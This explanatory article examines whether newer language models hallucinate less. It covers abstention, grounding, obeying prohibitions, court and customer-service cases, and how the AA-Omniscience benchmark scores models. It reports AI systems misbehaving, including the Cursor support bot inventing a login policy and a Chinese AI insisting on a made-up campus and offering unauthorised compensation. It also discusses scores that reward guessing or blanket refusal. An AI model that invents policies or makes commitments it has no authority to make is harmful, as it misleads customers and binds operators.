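# Whether newer language models hallucinate less: admitting uncertainty, keeping to sources and obeying prohibitions

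## Hallucination and the three behaviours that might reduce it

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it is supposedly based on. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Companies use them to answer customers, draft documents and summarise web searches, and an invented answer can mislead someone who has no easy way to notice it.

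People who run AI assistants often hear that a newer model will make fewer things up. The usual explanation is that the newer model admits when it is unsure, keeps to the documents it receives, and obeys rules such as "never promise a delivery date". These three behaviours fail in different ways, and a model may improve at one but not another.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For the text so far, it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. A sampling program then picks a token, usually at random but weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. If x stands for the input and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of an answer, the chance of getting exactly that answer is

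P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Each factor measures how likely a token is as a continuation, not how likely the finished sentence is to be true. Because the model picks each token partly at random, the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. A fact that appears thousands of times in the text, such as the capital of France, ends up with nearly all the probability. The delivery date of one customer's parcel never appeared in the text, but a weekday is still a very likely continuation of "Your parcel will arrive on". The model can also produce "I don't know", and how likely it is to do so when it lacks the fact depends largely on its training.

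A customer's question is only part of the input. The operator, the company that runs the assistant, writes a system prompt containing standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Further training makes the model more likely to follow these instructions, but they are still only text in the input, and the model can still break them. Many operators also use retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds passages from them to the input. The model can then use a policy that was not in its training data. A question that the model must answer from training alone, without retrieved or other supplied text, is called a closed-book question. Some assistants can also call tools, which means that the model writes a request, another program carries it out, and the result is returned as more text.

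An online shop might have a support assistant. Retrieval gives the assistant the shop's policy documents, a tool lets it look up an order's tracking record, and the system prompt forbids it to promise delivery dates. A prohibition like this is called a negative instruction.

### False claims and unsupported claims

Suppose the shop's policy page lists a 30-day return period, but the shop has since cut it to 14 days without updating the page. An assistant that answers "30 days" reports its source faithfully but misinforms the customer. One that answers "14 days" happens to be right, though nothing in its documents supports the figure. An answer of "60 days" is false and unsupported.

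A claim can be false or unsupported by the documents, and neither implies the other. All three answers count as hallucinations under the definition above if the assistant presents them as the shop's written policy, but they need different fixes. To fix the first, someone has to edit a web page. A tester who compares answers only with the documents will accept that first answer, while one who checks only the facts will accept "14 days", which was right by luck.

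A German case from 2026 shows both failures in one answer. Google's AI Overviews are model-written summaries that appear above the search results, with links to sources. Heaton's *You can't blame the AI* (2026) reports that the summaries tied two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, connections that appeared in none of the cited sources. On 9 June the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable, rejecting its argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. ASIS International's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) reports that the publishers had sent a cease-and-desist letter earlier in the year and Google had left the claims uncorrected. The case shows that giving a model sources does not ensure that its answer stays within them.

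### What each behaviour can prevent

Three customers write to the shop. The first asks whether a kettle works on 110 volts. No document covers this, but the assistant guesses that the kettle does and states it as fact. The second asks how to return a coat. The assistant gives the return period from the policy page, then adds that the shop will send a prepaid label, which the policy doesn't mention. The third asks when a parcel will arrive. The tracking record shows only that it left the depot on Wednesday, but the assistant promises delivery on Friday.

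Abstention, which means declining to give a specific answer, would have prevented the first failure. The assistant could have said "I don't know" or asked the customer for the model number. But abstention removes only the errors that come from guessing. Suppose the assistant answers 100 questions about products, 70 correctly and 30 wrongly. In 20 of the 30, its probabilities were spread over several answers. In the other 10, it had picked up a wrong fact in training and gave that answer nearly all the probability. A model that abstained whenever its probabilities were spread would replace the 20 guesses with "I don't know", but the 10 confident errors would remain. The number of correct answers would stay at 70 at best, and would fall to 65 if the model also abstained on five questions it would have got right. A fair score has to count that loss along with the reduction in errors. The owner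 of the kettle would also still learn nothing about voltage unless somebody put the specification where the assistant could find it.

The invented label is a failure of grounding, the practice of keeping every claim in an answer within what the supplied documents support. Perfect grounding would have removed the sentence about the label, but it would have kept the outdated 30-day period, because a grounded answer repeats the errors in the documents it draws on. Writing about an assistant at the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, the University of Sydney (2026) pointed out that a weak grounding step can produce outdated prices. A strong one can too, if the price list is out of date. The shopper sees the same wrong price in both cases, and only someone who compares the answer with the list can tell whether the grounding step or the list needs fixing.

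The Friday promise may be both a hallucination and a breach of the rule, or only a breach. If the tracking record ends at the depot, nothing supports "Friday", so the promise is both, even if the parcel does arrive that day. If the record shows a delivery slot booked with the courier for Friday, the date is supported and the promise is not a hallucination, but it still breaks the rule because the system prompt forbade promising any date. (A record that gives only an estimate would support only "the courier expects Friday".) An assistant can also obey the rule by naming no date and still hallucinate, for example by saying that the parcel is in a depot it never reached.

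Obeying a prohibition therefore reduces hallucinations only where the forbidden statements would have been unfounded. If a model breaks a rule by saying something that turns out to be true, a count of false claims will not include it. Inventions that no rule covers will likewise be missing from a count of broken rules.

The shop forbids the statement even when it is true because a promise creates an expectation, and perhaps an obligation, that a description of the parcel's progress does not. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* bases the legal argument on apparent authority, the doctrine that a business can be bound when its own conduct leads a reasonable customer to rely on its agent. A chatbot with the shop's branding and an official support role invites that reliance. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that businesses in Britain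 are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal.

A court in China reached a different result on different facts. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes a user named Liang who asked an AI system about a university in June 2025. The system invented a campus and insisted that it existed when he objected. Once he produced evidence, it offered him 100,000 yuan in compensation if its content was incorrect and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did. The court dismissed the claim, in January 2026 according to the law firm Gowling WLG. It reasoned that an AI system cannot make a binding declaration of intent, that the developer had not authorised it to do so on the company's behalf, and that Liang had shown no actual harm. Better knowledge of Chinese universities would have prevented the false claim that led to the offer,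 but it would not have stopped the system from making unauthorised commitments in other situations. The ruling offers little reassurance to a shop, though, because a shop installs its assistant to deal with customers in its name.

### Three cases from customer service

The best-known dispute over a support chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

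Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people and that the correct information was elsewhere on its site. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

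The Air Canada ruling does not establish whether an AI hallucinated, though later accounts often describe the case that way. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and a fixed reply that an employee wrote and never updated would have produced the same words. Historically, the case matters more for who is liable than for how models fail. Still, the chatbot's answer contradicted the page it linked to, which is the kind of fault that grounding tests are meant to detect.

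In April 2025 the AI support bot for Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, clearly invented a login policy. Cursor was logging users out whenever they switched between devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that those who wrote to support got an email from the bot, "Sam", saying that the logouts were expected under the new policy. The email, as quoted by eWeek, also gave a reason for the rule, describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Reports of cancelled subscriptions followed, and the co-founder Michael Truell apologised in public. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the company refunded the developer who had raised the matter, began to label AI replies to support emails, and traced the logouts to a software bug that appeared on slow connections.

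When the complaints came in, the staff did not know the true cause, so no document could have supplied it. The only good reply was to admit not knowing the cause and to message an engineer. Customers instead received a made-up policy, which is worse than a wrong guess about a bug, because customers who would wait for a bug to be fixed may cancel over a policy.

The nearest counterpart from 2026 involves Zach Giacomelli, who wanted to sell his BMW X3 back to the dealership BMW Toronto. In an exchange of texts, "Quinn" offered him C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on the car. According to *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026), which draws on a CBC News report, a salesperson then phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot, that the offer was an error and that the dealership would pay at most C$20,000. No court took up the matter, but the dealership reinstated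 the offer after CBC News contacted it.

The sales manager said a human employee's miscommunication led the chatbot, Quinn, to treat the customer's debt as the price the dealership was willing to pay. The figure was real but the claim built on it was false, so checking that the amount appeared in the records would not have caught the error. It is hard to tell from outside how much a better model would have helped. It might have flagged a loan balance as an odd basis for a valuation, or it might have had too little information to do so. The dealership's remedy did not depend on which was true. According to Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000*, it decided that from then on only employees would present buy-back offers, and that customers would be told when they were dealing with AI.

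### Changing the model or changing the system

BMW Toronto's remedy took a decision away from the model. The shop could do something similar by adding an output check, a separate program or model that inspects each answer before the customer sees it. The check would block any reply that contains a delivery date. Alternatively, the shop could buy a newer model and change nothing else. Either measure might reduce the number of broken promises, but if the shop takes both in the same week, it will not know which one caused any reduction.

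To compare how much a newer model reduces errors with how much changes to the system around it do, the shop needs one fixed set of customer questions and four trials. The first trial runs the present model in the present system. The second uses the newer model with the same documents, tools and system prompt. The third keeps the present model and changes only the system, and the fourth changes both. The shop asks each question several times in each trial, since answers vary from run to run. For every trial it counts false answers, claims that its documents do not support and promises that its rules forbid. It also counts the questions answered correctly, because an assistant that declines everything would otherwise look perfect. The fourth trial tests whether the gains overlap. For example, if the output check already stops every date, a more obedient model has little left to improve on that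 rule.

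## Measuring whether a model admits uncertainty

To measure whether a model admits uncertainty, a tester asks it questions it may not be able to answer and counts how often it is right, wrong or declines to answer. Closed-book questions, which the model must answer without looking anything up, are the simplest to use. If the shop's assistant can search a catalogue for the kettle's voltage, a wrong answer might come from a poor search, a faulty catalogue or a guess, and the tester has to work out which.

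AA-Omniscience is a public test of closed-book questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs independent tests of language models, launched it in November 2025 and adds scores for new models as they come out.

### From question to score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made the original 6,000 questions. A program based on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. It then rewrote or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has more than one right answer, so the program narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team also tested models from several developers to make sure the questions were hard enough. Each answer is short and exact, such as a name, a date or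 a number.

The model under test receives a question without documents or tools. Its system prompt tells it to give only the answer, but to say so clearly if it does not know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

A second model, the grader, compares the reply with a reference answer and assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it cannot be certain without checking a table, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

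Some replies fall between these grades. In one of the grader's worked examples, the model's reply is that it does not know who first proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply counts as not attempted and receives neither credit nor a penalty.

Suppose a model gets c questions right, p partly right and i wrong, and abstains on a. With N = c + p + i + a, the test's three scores are

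Accuracy = c / N

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

The hallucination rate excludes right answers and measures what share of the remaining responses are wrong. The net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores the rest. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0.

### What a wrong answer costs

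In December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The gap between those two figures is the share of wrong answers, so about 12 answers in 100 are wrong. The model failed to give a correct answer to 21 questions in 100, and 12 of 21 is a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. (Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could lie anywhere between about 51% and 63%.)

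Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4% on the same page. Suppose its accuracy is 48%. That is a little below the 50% that Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives for an earlier question set, on which most models scored higher than on this one. Argon would then fail to answer 52 questions in 100 correctly, and would give wrong answers to about 2 of them (4% of 52).

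Fable gives 31 more right answers in 100 than Argon, and 10 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer costs. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs k and an abstention counts as 0, then 100 questions are worth

Fable: 79 − 12k

Argon: 48 − 2k

The two are equal when 31 = 10k, so Argon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. This break-even ratio does not depend much on the assumed accuracy. It would be about 3.5 at 45% accuracy and about 2.9 at 50%.

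For the shop, a right answer might save $5 of staff time, while a wrong one costs $20 in returns and apologies, so the ratio is 4. When the assistant declines, an employee answers, as would happen without an assistant. Over 100 questions, Fable would save the shop $395 and cost it $240, a gain of $155, while Argon would save $240 and cost $40, a gain of $200. If a wrong answer cost only $10, Fable would be ahead by $275 to $220. This calculation depends on the shop's questions being as hard as the test's, which they probably are not. Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's standing on their test will be the same on easier or harder questions.

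The net score assumes a ratio of 1, so models that behave very differently can get similar scores. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis gave Argon a net score of 42 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 43. Astra had 63% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 51%, which is about 19 wrong answers in 100. Argon had 50% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 15%, which is between 7 and 8 wrong answers in 100. At the shop's ratio of 4, Astra's answers would have done more harm than good.

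### Answering only above a threshold

The same arithmetic shows when a model should answer a single question. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an error loses k points, and declining scores 0. A model with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)k on average by answering, so it should answer only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). If t is this threshold, then k = t / (1 − t). A test designed to make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds t should therefore deduct t / (1 − t) points for each error.

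| Answer only above this confidence | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 33% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 50% sure. Fable and Argon would score equally if the penalty were about 3.1 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 76%. An operator who wants an assistant to answer only when it is at least 80% sure would therefore prefer Argon, if both models kept behaving as they did in the test.

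A different instruction could change how readily the models answer. The test's system prompt doesn't say how sure a model must be to answer, so one model might decline whenever it is less than 50% sure and another whenever it is less than 90% sure, and both would be following the prompt. Argon's low hallucination rate could mean that it is better at telling which questions it can answer, or only that it is more cautious. A tester can find out which by stating the penalty for an error in the prompt and running the questions at several confidence thresholds. If Fable, when told that an error loses three points, declines most of the questions it would have got wrong and few of the others, the shop can use Fable's knowledge with fewer of its errors.

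The rule also depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose the threshold is 75% and a model answers a group of questions with 80% confidence, but gets only 60% of them right. Each answer is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model would have done better to decline them all. A tester can check calibration by asking for a confidence figure with every answer, grouping answers with similar figures and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Some tests already request a confidence score with each answer, including HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question exam that Artificial Analysis also runs.

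### How accuracy hides guessing

A test that reports only accuracy does not penalize errors. The confidence threshold for answering is then 0%, so any guess scores at least as well as declining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. A guess of 10 September has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the same guess would lose almost a full point on average.

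OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first four rows below are OpenAI's figures or follow directly from them, and the last two come from applying the AA-Omniscience formulas to those figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 46% | 24% |
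| Hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |
| Net score | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than the newer model. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 99 and the newer model answered 48, but the extra answers included only two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. The newer model is the better choice unless a wrong answer does less than about one twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. Developers who rank their models by accuracy therefore favour the one that guesses, and this affects how they train the next one.

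The newer model's result is still poor. Its net score is below zero, so at a ratio of 1 it would have scored higher by declining every question.

OpenAI and Artificial Analysis also define "hallucination rate" differently. OpenAI uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The AA-Omniscience definition gives 33% for the same replies. Rates from two sources are directly comparable only if they use the same denominator.

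### Low rates without much knowledge

A model that declined every AA-Omniscience question would have a hallucination rate and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point for an error. A model that got half the questions right and half wrong would then score 25 instead of 0, placing it above one that declined them all.

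Extreme caution can still earn points in the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. The index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would get the full 5 points for non-hallucination. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would also get 5 points, all for accuracy.

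LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the December results page, at 8%. It can be easier for a small model to recognise which questions it cannot answer. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A model that has no Māori can simply decline, while one that has a little must judge whether it has enough to answer. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate and still give very few right answers, so a buyer should check accuracy too.

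The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose the shop's current model answers 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. A newer model answers 85 right and 5 wrong, and declines 10. It makes half as many errors, but its rate is 5 out of 15, or 33%, because it answers most of the questions the older model declined. Wrong answers as a share of all questions are a better measure of how many customers will receive a wrong answer.

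### When the grader or the questions change

Artificial Analysis has used at least three models to grade answers on AA-Omniscience. It started with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, which had agreed with human graders more closely than the other models tested. It later used Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and on 6 August 2026 it switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that this last update moved most models by less than a point on the Intelligence Index. This doesn't show how much their AA-Omniscience scores changed, because the index averages many tests and the update changed several of them. At the index's current weights, a six-point rise in both accuracy and the non-hallucination rate would add only 0.9 points to a model's total.

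Graders can differ because the written rules leave room for judgement. In the original instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference answer is 28, because it gives more detail than required. A grader that follows the first example more closely will mark the same reply differently from one that follows the second more closely.

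Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 of the question set on 27 October 2026. According to the company, the new set has 3,000 questions. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

Removing easy questions from a test can lower a model's accuracy and net score without changing its hallucination rate. For example, a model that gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20, has an accuracy of 60%, a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 50%. If the tester removes 30 of the questions it got right, its accuracy falls to 43% (30 out of 70) and its net score to 14, although the model has not changed. The hallucination rate stays at 50% because its calculation excludes correct answers.

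Argon's hallucination rate nonetheless fell from 15% on the old set to 4% on the new one, and dropping easy questions would not do that by itself. The grader was GPT-5.6 Luna both times. The corrections may have contributed. If a reference answer is faulty, the grader marks a correct reply as wrong, and these grading mistakes make up a larger share of the recorded errors when a model makes few real ones. The new questions may also have suited Argon better, or Google may have altered the model. Only running one fixed version of Argon on both sets could separate these explanations. The fall is therefore not evidence that Argon became more honest between September and December.

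### The invitation to abstain

The AA-Omniscience prompt tells every model that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A shop's system prompt may include no such instruction, and may even encourage guessing with a line such as "always give the customer a helpful answer". The test's scores therefore measure how models behave with that instruction, and models may guess more without it.

The test also differs from customer use because it asks for a bare answer. Customers usually receive a few sentences, in which an assistant can give a guess with a warning, or state one fact firmly and hedge another. A single mark for a short answer does not measure how well a model does this.

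The shop can measure the effect of inviting the model to say "I don't know" by running its own questions once with the current system prompt and once with a sentence added that permits this answer. If the added sentence removes most of the wrong answers, the shop has found a free improvement that doesn't require a newer model.

### Building a private test

AA-Omniscience cannot count unneeded abstentions, which are refusals to answer questions the model could have answered correctly. The grader records every declined question as not attempted, whether or not the model would have been right. To count unneeded abstentions, the shop needs its own test with both answerable and unanswerable questions, and a second run in which the model has to guess.

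The answerable questions should cover stable facts that a general model might have learned, such as the mains voltage in Canada or the hottest wash that merino wool can stand. An employee writes a reference answer for each, and names the product, country and unit so that only one answer is right. Yes-or-no questions are a poor choice because half of blind guesses would be correct.

The unanswerable questions should ask for facts that no one could get from the message and general knowledge alone. A customer might ask for the wattage of a kettle whose model number the employee has made up, or whether a charger fits "my phone" without naming the phone. For each question, the employee also writes down what a good reply would do, such as declining to answer or questioning whether the kettle exists, or asking which phone the customer has. The unanswerable questions should look like the answerable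 ones, because if the former were all odd and the latter all ordinary, a model could do well by declining anything odd.

The shop first runs every question with its real system prompt, but with documents and tools switched off. It then takes the answerable questions that the model declined and asks each one five more times, telling the model to give its best answer regardless. The shop counts the original refusal as an unneeded abstention if the model is right in at least four of the five runs, since one right answer in five could be luck.

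Suppose the shop tests its present model and a newer one on 100 questions of each kind and gets these results:

| | Present model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 70 | 66 |
| Answerable: wrong | 25 | 10 |
| Answerable: declined | 5 | 24 |
| Unneeded abstentions among those declined | 1 | 9 |
| Unanswerable: made up an answer | 60 | 15 |
| Unanswerable: declined or asked for details | 40 | 85 |

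The newer model got 66 of the answerable questions right and unnecessarily declined 9 that it could have answered, for a total of 75 it could have answered. Its rate of unnecessary abstention is 9 out of 75, or 12%, compared with about 1% for the present model, but it gives far fewer wrong answers of both kinds.

Half of the test questions are unanswerable, but the shop's customers probably ask fewer of those. If a tenth of real questions are unanswerable, the shop should give the results on answerable questions nine times the weight of the results on unanswerable ones. Out of 100 customers, the present model would then give 63 a right answer and about 28 a wrong or invented one, compared with about 59 and about 10 for the newer model. On these figures, the newer model is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right one does good.

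An employee should grade a sample of the replies by hand, including borderline ones, and compare the grades with the automatic grader's. The shop can first test the grader on the questions from version 1.1 that Artificial Analysis has published. When that version came out, Artificial Analysis found that 86 models scored on average within 0.2 points of their results on the private questions. The shop should keep its own questions unpublished to keep them out of later models' training data, and save every reply so that it can regrade them if it changes the grader. If it changes the questions, it has to run the current model again as well. It needs more questions to detect smaller differences.

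Reading the nine questions that the newer model declined unnecessarily may also suggest a fix. If most of them are about washing instructions, adding a page of those instructions to the shop's documents may be a better way to recover the answers than a prompt that makes the model more likely to answer questions of every kind.

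## What successive models show about admitting uncertainty

Between November 2025 and December 2026, the leading models improved greatly at answering AA-Omniscience questions correctly, but they did not become steadily more likely to say "I don't know". Google's models went from guessing at almost every question they could not answer to declining nearly all of them. The trend in OpenAI's models reversed more than once. Anthropic's models were cautious at first and guessed more often as their knowledge grew. An operator therefore cannot assume that a company's newest model guesses less than the one it replaces.

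### Separating knowledge from caution

A newer model can give fewer wrong answers because it gets more questions right, which leaves fewer to get wrong, or because it declines more of the questions it can't answer. Accuracy and hallucination rate together are enough to tell how much each contributed. If m is the share of questions a model did not get right and h is its hallucination rate, its share of wrong answers is m × h. For an older model (m₁, h₁) and a newer one (m₂, h₂), the wrong answers avoided split exactly into

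Avoided by knowing more = (m₁ − m₂) × (h₁ + h₂) / 2

Avoided by declining more = (h₁ − h₂) × (m₁ + m₂) / 2

Suppose the older model fails to answer 50 questions in 100 correctly, giving wrong answers to 80% of those and declining the rest, while the newer one fails on 40 and gives wrong answers to half. Wrong answers fall from 40 to 20. Answering more questions correctly accounts for 6.5 of the 20 avoided, and declining a larger share of the remaining questions accounts for 13.5. A negative figure means that the change added wrong answers.

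"Knowing more" here means answering correctly more often. Accuracy is only a rough measure of knowledge, because a model that guesses at everything will get a few answers right by luck, and a cautious model will sometimes decline a question it could have answered.

Scores from pages of different dates are not fully comparable, even when the questions are the same. Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13 when it came out and 16 on a later page. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 40 in June 2026 and 43 later. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, from The Decoder, gave Claude Opus 5 a hallucination rate of 50% at launch. Jackson and colleagues later listed an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, which imply a rate of about 62% (24 wrong answers among the 39 questions in 100 that it did not answer correctly). New graders or fresh runs probably account for these shifts. For a buyer,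 it is safer to compare two models on the same page where possible, and a gap of two or three points between pages is too small to rely on.

Chance also adds some noise. Artificial Analysis asks each model the 3,000 questions in version 1.1 once, and normally samples reasoning models' tokens partly at random, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. With a single run of that size, an accuracy near 79% could be off by about 1.5 points either way.

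### OpenAI: from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

Even before AA-Omniscience existed, newer models did not always hallucinate less. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, and reported their results on PersonQA, its own set of closed-book questions about people. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini, compared with 16% for o1, an earlier reasoning model. Many people had expected better reasoning to reduce hallucination.

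Yet o3 was also the most accurate of the three, with 59% to o1's 47% and o4-mini's 36%. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more correct ones and more false ones. The figures fit this. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, o1 left about 37 questions in 100 without a definite answer and o3 only 8. By the split above, o3's extra knowledge avoided about 7 wrong answers per 100 questions, but its greater readiness to answer added about 24. o4-mini did worse than o1 on both measures, with fewer right answers and three times as many wrong ones.

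GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Its small version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined half of the SimpleQA questions in OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini. The full-size model was less cautious. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience that November, GPT-5 ranked second for accuracy, behind xAI's Grok 4. But it was not among the three models with a net score above zero, so it gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

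GPT-5.1 did score above zero, even though it was less accurate than GPT-5, so it must have been more cautious and given fewer wrong answers. Its accuracy was below Grok 4's roughly 40%, and it got fewer questions wrong than right, so its hallucination rate cannot have been much above two-thirds.

Later models were less cautious. In the first half of 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the results page, at 57%, but Jackson and colleagues gave it a net score of 20. This means that for every 100 questions, it failed to answer 43 correctly and gave wrong answers to 37 of those, a hallucination rate of about 86%. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) puts the rate for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 92%, meaning that Sol almost always gave an answer even when it didn't know one.

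GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, brought the rate down to 51% while raising accuracy by four points to 63%. Wrong answers fell from about 38 per 100 questions to 19. About 3 of the 19 avoided errors came from knowing more, and 16 from declining more often. Artificial Analysis says that, unlike some other models, Astra improved without losing accuracy. For the shop, where a right answer saves $5 and a wrong one costs $20, answering 100 questions of this difficulty would have cost a net $459 with Sol and $62 with Astra. The shop would still have done better to send every question to an employee.

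OpenAI's own figures also show a large drop, but the company changed them on the day of release. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, included hallucination rates for both models. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the post from that day. Astra's rate was 4.2% in copies from 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. and 2% by 5:20 p.m. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI told the magazine that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance, and it kept changing the metric afterwards.

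Astra had about a third of Sol's rate in the early copies and about a fifth in the later one. Artificial Analysis independently found that Astra's rate was lower. The rates of 2% and 51% for the same model must come from different measurements, so a buyer who compares OpenAI's 2% with another company's AA-Omniscience rate will draw a badly wrong conclusion.

On version 1.1 of the test, Artificial Analysis lists no OpenAI model among the top three for accuracy, net score or hallucination rate.

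### Google: from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was the clearest early example of a model with broad knowledge that guessed when it lacked an answer. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it took first place with a net score of 13, and its accuracy was 14 points higher than that of Grok 4, the previous leader. Its hallucination rate was 88%.

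Google's launch material gave a more flattering picture by using a different test. SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 short factual questions that researchers at Google built in 2025 by removing faulty and repetitive items from OpenAI's SimpleQA. Google reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main score on this test is the harmonic mean of two figures: right answers as a share of all questions, and right answers as a share of those attempted. With c right answers, t attempts and N questions, it comes to

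F = 2c / (N + t)

A wrong answer adds one to the denominator of F and declining adds nothing, so the penalty for guessing is mild. An extra attempt raises F whenever its chance of being right exceeds F / 2. A model that already scores 72% gains by answering any question on which it is more than 36% sure, while AA-Omniscience's net score rewards an answer only above 50%. Guesses between those two thresholds will, on average, raise F but lower the net score.

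Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, guessed less than Gemini 3 Pro but otherwise changed little. On a page that included both models, Jackson and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16, and Gemini 3.1 Pro an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33. Wrong answers fell from 40 per 100 questions to 22, and the hallucination rate fell from about 91% to 49%. Since accuracy was flat, the entire improvement came from this drop rather than from better knowledge.

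Gemini 4 Argon went further in the same direction. On the original question set, its accuracy was 50% and its hallucination rate was 15%, which works out to between 7 and 8 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 22 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison is approximate because a different grader marked Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the drop is much too large for the change of grader alone to explain.

Accuracy fell by about five points at the same time. Argon may have been able to answer fewer questions correctly than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, or it may have declined some that it would have got right. If both models could answer the same number correctly, Argon declined about 20 questions in 100 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered, about 5 of them correctly and 15 incorrectly. Answers that are right a quarter of the time are worth giving only if a wrong answer does less than a third as much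 harm as a right answer does good. That seems unlikely in customer service, but it might be true of a quiz app.

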